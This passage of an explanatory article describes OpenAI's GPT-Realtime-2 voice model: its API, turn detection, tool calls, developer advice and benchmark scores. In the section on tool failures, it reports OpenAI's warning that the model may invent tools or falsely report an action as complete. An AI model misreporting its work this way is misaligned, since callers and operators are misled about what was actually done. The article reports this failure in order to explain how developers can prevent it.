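# GPT-Realtime-2: OpenAI's reasoning voice model of May 2026

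## What is GPT-Realtime-2, and what came before it?

GPT-Realtime-2 is an AI model that takes in speech and answers in speech. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released it on May 7, 2026, along with a model for live translation and another for live transcription. All three are for software developers, who build them into their own products, such as a hotel's booking line, through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), OpenAI's launch post, describes GPT-Realtime-2 as the company's first voice model with "GPT-5-class reasoning", a comparison with its GPT-5 family of text models.

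The release did not upgrade ChatGPT's voice mode. OpenAI suggested that similar features would reach it soon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new voice model brings GPT-5-level reasoning to real-time conversations*. The same report said that voice models had been much weaker than text models, especially reasoning models, and that the new model was meant to close this gap. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the later releases of GPT-Realtime-2.1 (July 6, 2026) and GPT-Live-1 (in the API from September 10), and endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models* lists GPT-Live-1.1 (November 19).

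### Voice agents and tokens

A voice agent is software that holds a spoken conversation and can act on what people say. Zillow, the American property site, is building one that is meant to handle a request to find homes within a buyer's budget, avoid busy streets and schedule a tour for Saturday. The model has to do this through tool calls, which are structured requests that tell Zillow's software to run the search or book the tour. OpenAI also has in mind agents that speak first, such as a travel app that tells a passenger about a late inbound flight and how to get to the new gate.

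Models of this kind process text and sound in small units called tokens, and OpenAI charges by the token. A text token is a short word or part of a longer one, and an audio token is a short stretch of sound. When OpenAI first sold live audio, its *Introducing the Realtime API* (2024) listed prices both per token and per minute. Dividing the per-minute price by the per-token price gives about 600 tokens for a minute of incoming speech and 1,200 for a minute of outgoing speech.

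The context window is the most tokens a model can take into account at once. If the 2024 rates still hold, a conversation split evenly between caller and model uses about 900 tokens a minute. The earlier models' 32,000-token window would then fill after about 35 minutes, and GPT-Realtime-2's 128,000-token window after well over two hours. Real sessions fill the window sooner, because the developer's instructions and the results of tool calls also take up room. In *gpt-realtime-1.5 is live in Realtime API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer described a set of instructions about 20,000 tokens long, which left about 12,000 tokens of the older window for the call.

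### One question, two designs

Suppose a traveller asks in a tense voice, "Is my connection still all right?"

In a cascaded system, separate models handle the question one after another. A speech recognition model turns the sound into text. A text model takes that text, perhaps looks up the flight with a tool call, and writes an answer, which a speech synthesis model reads aloud. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Realtime-2 and two new voice API models* (2026), most businesses with voice agents had built them this way, using Whisper or Deepgram for recognition, GPT-4 or Claude for reasoning, ElevenLabs or Cartesia for the voice, and their own code in between to manage turns and interruptions.

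The first step loses the traveller's tension, because the text model receives only the words. It also loses any stress on "my", which might have shown that somebody else's connection had just fallen through. When OpenAI introduced its alternative in 2024, it said that a chain often loses emotion, emphasis and accents, and causes a noticeable delay.

A single speech-to-speech model takes in the audio, works out what to say, requests the flight's status, and responds in audio. It doesn't have to go through a transcript, so the tone of the question can affect both what the model says and how it says it. In GPT-Realtime-2, the reasoning also happens inside this one model.

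OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends the older chain design for customer support and for work that needs approvals, because developers can store and check the text between the stages. A bank, for example, could hold back an answer until its own software had approved the wording. A speech-to-speech session can also produce a transcript, but a separate recognition model usually makes it alongside the conversation. As a contributor to the forum thread pointed out, that transcript may not match the voice model's interpretation of what the caller said, which is awkward if the company uses the transcript as its record of the call.

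Developers of a cascade can also replace one part without changing the rest. A speech-to-speech model comes with recognition, reasoning and voice as a package, so an update can improve one and make another worse, as some of OpenAI's customers found in early 2026.

### From the 2024 beta to GPT-Realtime-2

The Realtime API, OpenAI's interface for live audio sessions, opened as a public beta on October 1, 2024. It ran on a version of GPT-4o, then the company's main model, and offered six preset voices. The connection stayed open for the whole conversation and carried sound both ways. The system handled interruptions automatically, and the model could call tools. OpenAI limited even its largest customers to roughly 100 simultaneous sessions until it dropped the limit in February 2025.

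The beta ended on August 28, 2025, with the release of gpt-realtime. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025) announced that agents could now take ordinary phone calls, accept images, and connect to outside tools through MCP, a common standard for such connections. A slow tool call no longer interrupted the conversation. OpenAI also added two voices and cut the price by 20%.

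OpenAI compared gpt-realtime with its predecessor of December 2024. Accuracy on Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning questions, rose from 65.6% to 82.8%. The score for following instructions over several turns rose from 20.6% to 30.5% on an audio version of MultiChallenge, and the score for tool calls rose from 49.7% to 66.5% on an audio version of ComplexFuncBench. These are large gains, though the instruction score started low. The underlying model may not have been new. In *Introducing gpt-realtime*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) had expected a relative of GPT-5, which had come out three weeks earlier, but found that gpt-realtime had the same October 2023 knowledge cutoff and token limits as the GPT-4o version it replaced.

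OpenAI next released gpt-realtime-1.5, a smaller step at unchanged prices, on February 23, 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI ships API upgrades targeting voice reliability and agent speed for developers* reported that in OpenAI's internal tests, the model was about 10% better at transcribing letters and digits, 7% better at following instructions and 5% better at spoken reasoning. OpenAI also promised better pacing and intonation, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's latest GPT-5.3-Codex and audio models now on Microsoft Foundry*.

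Many developers in the forum thread reported the opposite about the voice itself. They welcomed the more accurate digits and smoother tool calls, but users working in Dutch, French, Hebrew and Japanese found the speech flatter or more robotic than before. When asked to laugh, the new model said the word "laugh". One developer randomly assigned callers on a French call-centre line to one of the two models, with identical instructions and tools. With gpt-realtime, 74 of 716 callers (10.3%) hung up on the agent, compared with 78 of 507 (15.4%) with gpt-realtime-1.5. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008), but it comes from one company and one language, and the developer linked it to intonation only by listening to some of the recordings. Several developers decided to stay with the older model, which OpenAI plans to shut down on January 20, 2027.

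GPT-Realtime-2 followed in May. Its main addition is reasoning before it replies. Developers can choose from five levels of reasoning effort, with "low" as the default. OpenAI also quadrupled the context window and let the model make several tool calls at once. Developers can switch on preambles, short phrases such as "let me check that" that fill the wait before an answer. When something fails, the model can now say so, where earlier versions might have gone silent. OpenAI claimed better retention of names and specialist terms, including medical ones, and finer control over tone.

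The scores in these announcements are inconsistent with one another. In August 2025, OpenAI reported a score of 82.8% on Big Bench Audio for gpt-realtime. In the May 2026 comparison, as The Decoder reported it, gpt-realtime-1.5 scored 81.4%, although OpenAI had presented that model as an improvement on the same test. The testing or grading presumably changed in between, so scores are comparable only within the same announcement.

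### Specification

The details below come from *gpt-realtime-2*, the model's page in OpenAI's developer documentation. The figures in brackets are for the original gpt-realtime and come from OpenAI's *gpt-realtime*.

| Property | GPT-Realtime-2 |
|---|---|
| Input | Text, audio, images |
| Output | Text, audio |
| Context window | 128,000 tokens (earlier: 32,000) |
| Maximum output | 32,000 tokens (earlier: 4,096) |
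| Knowledge cutoff | September 30, 2024 (earlier: October 1, 2023) |
| Supported | Tool calls, adjustable reasoning effort |
| Not supported | Video, structured outputs, fine-tuning, predicted outputs |

GPT-Realtime-2 does not support structured outputs, which force a reply into a format the developer has fixed in advance. It also does not support fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples, so a company that wants the model to behave differently has to rely on written instructions. Predicted outputs, also unsupported, speed up replies whose text is mostly known beforehand, which matters more for editing documents than for conversation. An app can add still pictures to a session, but the model cannot process live video.

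Realtime sessions stream sound in both directions, although OpenAI's page also lists "streaming" as unsupported. That entry probably refers to a separate option in OpenAI's text interfaces.

The model's knowledge cutoff was 19 months before its release. For anything more recent, such as a price or a change of law, it relies on the developer's instructions or what it can look up with a tool.

### The two companion models

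GPT-Realtime-Translate turns speech in more than 70 languages into speech in 13, and supplies a running transcript. It works as an interpreter and does not converse. OpenAI's *Realtime and audio*, an overview for developers, explains that a translation session has no turns, so translated audio streams out as the speaker's audio comes in, without waiting for a pause. Deutsche Telekom was testing it for customer support at launch, and the video site Vimeo showed it translating a product video during playback. GPT-Realtime-Whisper produces only text, for uses such as live captions and meeting notes. Developers can shorten its delay to get partial text earlier, or lengthen it to get a transcript that may be more accurate. Both models have a 16,000-token context window and a 2,000-token output limit, much smaller than GPT-Realtime-2's, and OpenAI charges for both by the minute.

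### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has not published the size, architecture, training data or training methods of any of the three models, as DeepLearning.AI noted in *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how GPT-Realtime-2 is related to GPT-5, or whether it is a direct descendant. Both models have a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, which is weak evidence of a shared origin. But OpenAI's *GPT-Realtime-Whisper* gives the same cutoff for a model that only transcribes, so the date may reflect little more than shared training data.

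## What happens during a conversation with the model?

GPT-Realtime-2 is turn-based, meaning it waits for a speaker to finish before it replies. Each conversation takes place in a session, during which the developer's software and OpenAI's servers exchange sound, along with short messages that OpenAI calls events. The developer's software sends some events, such as a request to start a reply, and OpenAI's servers send others, such as a notice that the caller has begun to speak.

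A phone call to a fictional dental practice can show how the parts fit together. The practice uses GPT-Realtime-2 to answer its phone. On Friday, May 8, 2026, a patient named Pfister calls to move an appointment to Tuesday, changes that to Thursday while the agent is checking the diary, and spells out the surname. The practice's tools are also fictional, but the events are the ones OpenAI documents.

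### Connecting

Pfister is calling from an ordinary phone, so the practice connects through SIP, a protocol for making phone calls over the internet. OpenAI's *Realtime API with SIP* sets out the steps. The practice buys a phone number from a company such as Twilio, which turns calls into internet traffic and passes them to OpenAI. When Pfister rings, OpenAI sends the practice's server the call's ID and the caller's number. The server can reject the call, or accept it and specify the model, instructions and tools. It can then open a second connection to the same call to follow events and send commands. OpenAI's sample code uses this connection to make the agent open with a greeting. Later the server can transfer the caller to a receptionist or hang up.

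For patients who talk to the agent on a website or in an app, OpenAI recommends WebRTC, a standard for live audio and video that browsers support. WebRTC handles the microphone and playback, and events travel on a separate channel. The practice's API key works like a password for its OpenAI account, so the practice has to keep it out of the web page, where anyone could copy it. OpenAI's *Realtime API with WebRTC* describes two ways to do this. The practice's server can obtain a short-lived key, which the browser uses to connect to OpenAI directly, or the browser can send its connection request to the practice's server, which forwards it with the real key. OpenAI considers the second way simpler, although every session then depends on the practice's server to start.

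The third option is WebSocket, a general-purpose two-way connection. It suits software that runs on a server and already receives the audio, such as a call-centre system. The developer's code must do more, sending the caller's audio in chunks and managing playback itself. OpenAI's *Realtime API with WebSocket* recommends WebRTC for browsers and mobile apps because WebRTC is usually more robust there.

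### Setting up the session

The practice's software sends the session's settings, which include written instructions, tool definitions, a voice and a method for detecting the end of a turn. There are ten built-in voices. According to OpenAI's *Realtime conversations*, developers can change most settings at any time, but they can't change the voice once the model has spoken in that session. A session can last up to 60 minutes.

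The instructions might cover the practice's opening hours, the agent's manner and when to transfer a caller. They should also give today's date, so that the model can work out which Thursday the patient means. Each tool definition has a name, a description and a list of the details the tool requires. The model relies on the descriptions to decide whether to call a tool and which details to enter. The practice's four tools check openings, find an appointment, look up a policy and move an appointment.

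The instructions and tool definitions may have a much lower limit than the 128,000-token context window. In *Realtime API instruction limit (16,384 tokens) is too low*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that a session with about 17,800 tokens of instructions and tools started normally, while one with about 31,300 failed before any conversation had taken place. The counts are the developer's estimates, and a fault in the service could have caused the failure. A company that wants to load a long policy manual at the start should still test this first, or let the model look up passages with a tool.

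### Detecting the end of a turn

As Pfister speaks, the sound streams to OpenAI. The Realtime API's voice activity detection (VAD) determines when speech starts and stops. OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* describes two versions.

The default version, server VAD, uses silence to detect the end of a turn. Developers can set how loud a sound must be to count as speech and how long a silence ends the turn. OpenAI's example uses half a second. With that setting, if Pfister says "I'd like to move my appointment to" and then looks at a calendar for a second, the agent will reply before the request is finished. A longer setting would prevent this but would lengthen the wait before every reply.

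Semantic VAD also uses the speaker's words. A classifier estimates the probability that the speaker has finished, and the API waits longer when that probability is low, for example after a trailing "ummm". Developers can set eagerness to low, medium or high. Low gives people more time, and high ends the turn as soon as possible.

A caller spelling a surname is probably hard for both versions to handle, because people pause between letters and "P, F, I, S" gives little sign of whether another letter is coming. The settings can change during a call, so the practice could increase the allowed pause length just before the agent asks for the spelling.

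Developers can also turn detection off and let people hold down a key while they talk. OpenAI notes that this can feel fast, since the system doesn't have to wait for a silence. Or developers can keep detection on but stop the API from replying automatically, so that their software can check the request or add information first. If a caller goes quiet, an optional timer can make the agent speak again after 5 to 30 seconds. OpenAI's *Realtime*, the technical reference for the interface, specifies that the timer works only with server VAD.

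When the caller's turn ends, the API adds the audio to the conversation and, by default, starts a response. If the practice has asked for a transcript of the caller's words, the transcript may arrive before or after the response. Software that screens the transcript may therefore be too late to stop a response unless the developer has turned off automatic responses.

### Reasoning and speaking

The caller hears nothing while the model reasons, and more reasoning usually means a longer wait. A long silence can sound like a dropped line, so the model can start with a preamble, such as "I'll check Tuesday for you." The preamble is not the reasoning read aloud, and OpenAI's prompting guide advises developers not to ask the model to reveal its reasoning.

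A response can therefore have several parts, which the API labels by phase. According to the guide, preambles and tool calls belong to the "commentary" phase, and the completed reply is labeled "final_answer". Microsoft, which offers the model through its Azure cloud service, documents the same two phases. The labels let an app treat the parts differently. For example, it could briefly show "checking Tuesday" on the screen but save only the final answer in the patient's record.

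The API streams the reply as short pieces of audio, along with a transcript. The model generates speech faster than a person can listen to it, so when a caller interrupts, the model may already have generated the whole reply even if the caller has heard only the first few words.

### A tool call as a round trip

When the agent checks the practice's diary, the tool call takes four steps:

1. The model produces a tool call with the name of the tool, the arguments (the details to use) and an ID.
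2. The practice's software reads the call and runs its own code, in this case a search of the diary.
3. The software adds the result to the conversation, with the same ID.
4. The software asks for a new response, and the model tells the caller what the search found.

Here is the check for Tuesday, shortened and with fictional details. The first message comes from the model and the second from the practice's software.

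```json
{"type": "function_call", "name": "check_openings",
 "call_id": "call_1", "arguments": "{\"date\": \"2026-05-12\"}"}

{"type": "function_call_output", "call_id": "call_1",
 "output": "{\"openings\": [\"11:00\"]}"}
```

If the software skips the fourth step, the caller hears nothing, because adding the result to the conversation does not make the agent speak.

Once the model knows Pfister's name, it can look up the existing appointment and the practice's policy on late changes at the same time, because neither search depends on the other. The IDs show which result belongs to which search. At launch, OpenAI also promoted spoken progress reports, such as "checking your calendar", that tell callers what the agent is doing.

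When a tool fails, the prompting guide suggests a short explanation without technical error messages. If the agent may have misheard a name or number, it should read back the value it used and ask for a correction. If the problem may be temporary, it can offer to try once more. After repeated failures, it should suggest another option, such as speaking to a member of staff.

A false report of success is more serious, because Pfister could turn up on Thursday for an appointment that doesn't exist. OpenAI warns that the model may invent a tool name or report an action as complete when it isn't if the instructions mention a tool that is missing from the session. A developer can cause this mismatch by accident, for instance by naming a tool `search_orders` but referring to it as `lookup_order` in the instructions. The guide recommends checking that the tools named in the instructions match those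 in the session, and telling the model to report an action as complete only after the tool call has succeeded.

### When the caller interrupts

By default, the API cancels the response as soon as it detects speech, and starts a new one when the caller has finished. Since the model may already have generated the whole reply, the system also has to stop the playback and remove the part the caller didn't hear from the conversation. If the agent is listing four openings and Pfister interrupts after the second to ask, "What was that last one?", an agent with all four still in the conversation might repeat the fourth instead of the second.

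On phone calls and WebRTC connections, OpenAI's server tracks how much audio has played and automatically removes the rest. With WebSocket, the developer's software has to stop playback, note how many milliseconds the caller heard, and send that number to the API.

When a caller interrupts a reply, OpenAI's server keeps the audio up to the interruption but deletes the reply's text. The model doesn't have enough information to match each word to an exact moment in the audio, so a shortened transcript could still include words the caller didn't hear. A company that needs a written record of exactly what a caller heard would have to create one from the audio.

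OpenAI's guide to conversations covers the cancelled response but does not mention unfinished reasoning. According to Microsoft, if someone interrupts while the model is thinking, the model discards its current chain of thought and starts a new turn. This fits OpenAI's description of cancelling a response, but Microsoft's page differs from OpenAI's in other respects. It gives a context window of 256,000 tokens, twice OpenAI's figure, and leaves out the highest reasoning setting.

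If Microsoft is right, the model keeps what the caller has said but loses any conclusions it had not yet spoken or acted on. This matters little when Pfister changes the day, because any reasoning about Tuesday is now useless. It is more wasteful when a cough or an "mm-hmm" sets off the speech detection, since the model may have to work through the same problem again. Developers can turn off automatic interruption, but the agent will then keep talking even when a caller wants to stop it.

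Cancelling a response also doesn't stop code that the practice's software is already running. When Pfister says "Thursday", the search for Tuesday continues, and its result may arrive after the correction. The software should then not request a reply to the old result, or the agent might still offer Tuesday. An unwanted search does no harm, but if the agent had moved the appointment straight away, Pfister's correction would have come too late. It is therefore safer for the agent to ask before making any change.

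### The whole call

The table below is an illustration with fictional tools and details. It shows only the main events, and a real agent might combine steps or take them in a different order.

| What happens | Main events and tool arguments |
|---|---|
| Pfister asks to move an appointment to Tuesday. | `speech_started`, `speech_stopped`, `response.created` |
| The agent says that it will check Tuesday, and calls a tool. Both belong to the commentary phase. | `check_openings` `{"date": "2026-05-12"}` |
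| During the search, Pfister changes the day to Thursday. The API removes any part of the preamble that has not played. | `speech_started`, `speech_stopped` |
| The Tuesday result arrives. The practice's software records it without asking for a reply. | `function_call_output` |
| The agent checks Thursday and finds an opening at 9:30. | `check_openings` `{"date": "2026-05-14"}` |
| The agent offers 9:30 and asks for the spelling of the surname. | Phase: `final_answer` |
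| Pfister spells the name. The agent reads back the letters, and Pfister confirms them. | No tool call |
| The agent makes two searches at once. | `find_appointment` `{"surname": "Pfister"}` and `get_policy` `{"topic": "rescheduling"}` |
| The agent describes the change, from Monday at 3:00 to Thursday at 9:30, and asks whether to go ahead. | Phase: `final_answer` |
| Pfister agrees, and the agent moves the appointment. | `move_appointment` `{"appointment_id": "A-2071", "new_start": "2026-05-14T09:30"}` |
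| The tool reports success, and the agent confirms the new time. | `function_call_output`, `response.create`, `response.done` |

### OpenAI's advice to developers

OpenAI's prompting guide recommends starting with short instructions, testing them, and adding rules only where the agent goes wrong. GPT-Realtime-2 follows instructions more literally than the earlier voice models, so an agent with the rule "Always ask for confirmation before doing anything" might ask for permission just to look at the diary. OpenAI suggests limiting the rule to actions that change a customer's data. Microsoft says instructions that mention only an "order ID" may need broader wording to cover callers who say "confirmation code".

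**Low reasoning effort is a good starting point.** More reasoning adds delay, and OpenAI considers the low setting suitable for most voice agents in everyday use, including customer support and order lookups. Developers can raise it if tests show that a task needs more reasoning. The guide advises developers moving from an older model to choose low "instead of the default", although the launch post says that low is the default. Setting it explicitly avoids the confusion.

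According to the guide, the model produces preambles by default, although the launch post presents them as a feature that developers can enable. They are useful before a slow search or a transfer to a colleague, but they needlessly delay quick answers and are out of place when a caller has just said "yes" or corrected a detail. OpenAI recommends one short sentence about the action, such as "I'll look up your appointment details," and advises against fillers such as "Hmm" or "Let me think".

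OpenAI advises developers to have the agent ask the caller to repeat anything unclear, without first calling a tool or trying to work out the missing part. If a caller says "check order three one" and the line cuts out, an agent that guesses may look up order 31, which could belong to somebody else.

Voice agents tend to answer whatever they hear, including background noise such as hold music, a television or a conversation across the room. OpenAI's solution is a tool called `wait_for_user`, which performs no action. The model calls it to end its turn without speaking, so it doesn't keep interrupting with "I didn't catch that."

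**Reading back exact values.** One wrong character can make a search fail or open the wrong person's account. The guide tells developers to have the agent collect one value at a time and treat spelled-out letters as a single word, so that "P, F, I, S, T, E, R" becomes "Pfister". The agent should then repeat the value before using it, so the caller can catch errors such as confusing F with S, which is easy to do on the phone. For numbers, OpenAI recommends reading back each digit, because a caller may miss an error in a number read as a whole. If the caller corrects one digit, the agent should repeat the entire number. Reading values back lengthens the call, so it makes most sense for details such as account numbers and email addresses, where a small error matters.

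OpenAI estimates that the 128,000-token window holds roughly one to two hours of dense two-way conversation, so the 60-minute limit will often end a session before speech alone fills the window. The remaining space is useful for customer records and the model's reasoning.

If a conversation outgrows the limit, the system drops the oldest messages first, according to RubyDoc.info's *OpenAI::Models::Realtime::RealtimeTruncation*, which documents OpenAI's library for the Ruby programming language. The limit is lower than the full window because the system reserves room for the model's output. An older model with a 32,000-token window could keep only about 28,000 tokens of conversation. If the same rule applies to GPT-Realtime-2, which can produce up to 32,000 tokens at once, about 96,000 tokens remain for conversation. At 900 tokens a minute, that is about 107 minutes of talk, which falls within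 OpenAI's estimate.

Information can also cause errors while it is still in the window. The full record of Pfister's call contains both Tuesday and Thursday, and the model has to work out which one still applies. When developers load earlier conversations or customer records into a session, OpenAI advises them to label what is current and what is background, and to specify which source to trust if two conflict. If Pfister rang back the next day, a note headed "current appointment: Thursday, 9:30" would be safer than a transcript of the first call.

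## What does "GPT-5-class reasoning" mean, and do the tests bear it out?

OpenAI's launch post does not define "GPT-5-class reasoning". The phrase could mean that OpenAI built GPT-Realtime-2 from a GPT-5 model, that it used similar methods to teach the voice model to reason, or that the voice model reasons as well as GPT-5. The third meaning matters most to a developer deciding which requests an agent can handle, but it has the least published evidence. OpenAI probably did use similar training methods. It may also have built the model from GPT-5, but outsiders can't check that. In tests, GPT-Realtime-2 solves spoken logic puzzles much better than OpenAI's earlier voice models, as long as the developer sets the reasoning effort high enough.

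### Signs of a family connection

GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025, nine months before GPT-Realtime-2. OpenAI's documentation page for the model, *GPT-5*, lists text and images as input and only text as output. If OpenAI started from a GPT-5 model, it must have trained that model further to take in and produce sound.

The knowledge cutoff that GPT-5 and GPT-Realtime-2 share is weak evidence of a common origin, because OpenAI's transcription model has it too. OpenAI's *gpt-realtime-1.5* lists the same cutoff for the previous voice model, which the company's prompting guide describes as "non-reasoning". The cutoff therefore moved forward one release before OpenAI added reasoning to the voice model.

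There is better evidence of similar training, though it is indirect. Both models generate reasoning tokens and let developers choose how much the model reasons. GPT-5 has four effort levels, and GPT-Realtime-2 has the same four plus xhigh. GPT-5 can also explain what it is doing before and between tool calls, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). GPT-Realtime-2 does much the same aloud in its preambles. OpenAI probably reused methods from its text models to build these features, but a model could have all of them and still give worse answers than GPT-5.

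### Reasoning tokens

Reasoning tokens are tokens a model generates to work on a problem before it answers. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* explains that a model uses them to break down a request and consider several approaches. The caller doesn't hear them and the developer can't read them, but they take up space in the context window, and OpenAI charges for them as output.

A short spoken reply can take many reasoning tokens, and a developer can see how many the model used. *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, gives the example of a model that uses 3,000 reasoning tokens and then returns a 300-token answer. OpenAI bills this as about 3,300 output tokens, and the usage report lists the reasoning tokens separately.

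OpenAI's guide also says that in a multi-step conversation with a text model, the system carries the questions and answers forward but discards the reasoning. If voice sessions work the same way, an agent that rules out three flights in its reasoning and tells the caller only about a fourth may have to work out again why it rejected the others.

### The five effort settings

OpenAI's prompting guide suggests uses for each setting:

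| Effort | Suggested uses |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Timers, smart-home commands, simple calendar checks |
| Low (default) | Customer support, order lookups, simple policy questions |
| Medium | Technical support, diagnostics, complex routing of calls |
| High | Work that needs high precision, decisions about escalating a case |
| Xhigh | Complex planning, critical triage, high-stakes use of several tools |

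The guide does not specify how many reasoning tokens any setting uses. Developers can also influence the amount of reasoning through their instructions. OpenAI suggests telling the model to answer simple lookups immediately and to reason before troubleshooting or using tools. Two agents on the same setting may therefore reason for different lengths of time.

In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-realtime model default reasoning*, a reply to nbo2 confirmed that the default reasoning level is low and noted that the Realtime API's technical reference had left this out.

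At launch, GPT-Realtime-2 took an average of 1.12 seconds to start replying aloud at minimal reasoning effort and 2.33 seconds at high, as *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reported.

### Big Bench Audio

OpenAI's main evidence for better reasoning is a score on Big Bench Audio, a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that independently compares AI models. The test has 1,000 recorded questions, which Artificial Analysis adapted from a written set called Big Bench Hard and recorded in 23 synthetic voices. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes four categories, with 250 questions in each:

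- **Formal fallacies:** decide whether a conclusion follows logically from a set of statements.
- **Navigate:** decide whether a list of steps and turns leads back to the starting point.
- **Object counting:** count the items of one kind in a list, such as the fruits.
- **Web of lies:** decide whether a person is telling the truth, given what several people say about one another.

In one web-of-lies question, Leda tells the truth and Alexis says Leda lies. Sal says Alexis lies. Phoebe says Sal tells the truth, and Gwenn says Phoebe tells the truth. Does Gwenn tell the truth?

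Since Leda is truthful, Alexis's accusation is false, so Alexis is a liar. Sal is therefore right about Alexis, Phoebe is right about Sal, and Gwenn is right about Phoebe, so the answer is yes. None of these steps is difficult, but a mistake in any of them can reverse the answer. Reasoning tokens let a model work through the whole chain before it answers.

The tested model hears the question and answers aloud. A second AI model, the judge, then compares the answer with the official one and marks it correct or incorrect.

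Artificial Analysis has changed the grading twice. Until March 2026, the judge was Claude Sonnet 3.5, and unanswered questions didn't count against a model. Artificial Analysis then switched to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and began counting unanswered questions as wrong. In May 2026, the month GPT-Realtime-2 came out, it updated the judge again to recognize correct final answers more reliably in long responses, including those that discuss wrong alternatives first.

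The last change could affect older voice models' scores. These models have no private reasoning, so they may work through a puzzle aloud, and the earlier judge may have marked some of their correct answers wrong. The leaderboard doesn't show which version of the grading produced each score. If Artificial Analysis hasn't regraded the older models, their scores may be somewhat too low.

### The scores

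The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, as of late November 2026. The last column is calculated from the scores.

| Model and effort | Correct | Wrong or unanswered, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2, high | 96.6% | 34 |
| GPT-Realtime-2, medium | 93.3% | 67 |
| gpt-realtime (August 2025) | 83.3% | 167 |
| gpt-realtime-1.5 (February 2026) | 81.4% | 186 |
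| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal | 71.8% | 282 |

OpenAI announced that GPT-Realtime-2 at high effort scored "15.2% higher" than gpt-realtime-1.5. The scores were 96.6% and 81.4%, so the gain was 15.2 percentage points, or about 19% in relative terms. The number of failures fell by more than four-fifths, from 186 to 34.

The gain looks slightly larger because the comparison is with gpt-realtime-1.5, which scores lower on the leaderboard than the older gpt-realtime. GPT-Realtime-2 scores 13.3 points higher than the older model.

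Raising the reasoning setting from minimal to medium adds 21.5 points, while raising it from medium to high adds only 3.3.

At minimal effort, GPT-Realtime-2 scored lower than two earlier models without reasoning, by 9.6 points against gpt-realtime-1.5 and 11.5 points against gpt-realtime. On 1,000 questions, chance would rarely account for a gap of more than a few points. A company that replaces gpt-realtime-1.5 with GPT-Realtime-2 and chooses minimal effort to keep replies quick could end up with an agent that reasons less well than before.

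One possible explanation is that the older models work through the puzzles aloud, while GPT-Realtime-2 at minimal effort gives a short answer with little reasoning, either aloud or in private. The published scores can't confirm this. OpenAI has since fixed much of the problem in GPT-Realtime-2.1, which scores 86.8% at minimal effort.

### The missing score for the default setting

Artificial Analysis lists no score for xhigh effort or for low, the default setting and the one OpenAI recommends for most voice agents. In its announcement, OpenAI used high effort for Big Bench Audio and xhigh for a test of instruction following. *τ-Elicitation* (2026), which tests how accurately voice agents record details such as names and codes, runs GPT-Realtime-2 at minimal and xhigh, but not at low.

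Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, may have published a score for low effort. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), its report on a competing voice model, gives GPT-Realtime-2 93.30% on Big Bench Audio. The report says that Alibaba tested GPT-Realtime-2 at low effort unless otherwise stated, and that the model answered in text. But 93.3% is also Artificial Analysis's score for medium effort. The match may be a coincidence, or Alibaba may have taken the published figure instead of running the test itself.

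If Alibaba did run the test at low effort, developers lose little on these puzzles by keeping the default. If it didn't, the low-effort score could be anywhere from 71.8% to 93.3%, assuming more effort doesn't make the model worse. At the bottom of that range, the default would be worse than gpt-realtime-1.5, and at the top it would be much better. Developers who rely on the default would have to test it on their own calls.

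*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares low and high effort on a different kind of task. It tested 12 AI models on 50 web tasks and games in which the situation keeps changing. In one task, the model has to win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600. The models receive a new screenshot every second and respond with actions such as clicks, so no speech is involved.

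GPT-Realtime-2 completed 15.33% of these timed tasks at low reasoning effort and 9.33% at high. It attempted each task three times, so that is 23 successes out of 150 compared with 14, a difference that could be chance. When the researchers paused the clock while the models were thinking, higher effort improved the results of all six models they tested that way, including GPT-Realtime-2. So the extra reasoning improved the model's decisions, but under time pressure some of them may have come too late. Delay matters less on a phone call than in an auction, since the caller will usually wait a few seconds.

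### From logic puzzles to hard requests

A high score on Big Bench Audio shows that a model can follow a short chain of logic in spoken English. It is much weaker evidence that the model can handle a request such as "Move my flight to the day after my sister's wedding, but only if I don't lose the refund on the hotel." An agent would have to find the date of the wedding, look up two sets of rules and perhaps ask a question. In the benchmark's puzzles, the speaker supplies every fact at once and never changes their mind.

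Questions in three of the four categories also have only two possible answers, such as yes or no. Someone who guessed would get about half of those right, or 37.5% of the whole test, so the 71.8% score at minimal effort is less impressive than it looks.

*Task-Aware Answer Preservation under Audio Compression for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) classes Big Bench Audio as "text-dominated" because the difficulty lies mainly in the wording of the questions. In the paper's experiments with two open models, compressing the audio changed the results only slightly. Big Bench Audio therefore doesn't show how well a model reasons when the line is bad or when the meaning depends on a caller's tone.

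Good results in English may not carry over to other languages. Alibaba translated the questions into 13 languages and found that its earlier model, Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime, scored 98.8% in English but 52.5% in Arabic and 51.5% in Thai. GPT-Realtime-2 may be more or less consistent across languages, which can't be judged from its English score.

The test has also become too easy to separate the best models. By late November 2026, eight models on the leaderboard had scored above 98%, led by Ming-3.0-audio-flash at 99.8%. Anyone can download the questions, so newer models may have been trained on them.

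The leaderboard also includes τ-Voice, a test in which agents handle simulated customer-service calls. GPT-Realtime-2 at high effort completed 39.8% of the tasks, compared with 38.8% for gpt-realtime-1.5. The newer model thus gained 15.2 points on logic puzzles but only one point on work that resembles what businesses want from a voice agent. Customer service also depends on hearing details correctly, following a company's rules and using tools, and an agent that fails at any of these can fail the task however well it reasons.

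### Comparisons with GPT-5 in text

The clearest way to test OpenAI's phrase would be to give GPT-5 hard questions in writing and GPT-Realtime-2 the same questions in speech, but no such test appears to have been published. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It compares GPT-5 with the original gpt-realtime and was published eight months before GPT-Realtime-2 came out.

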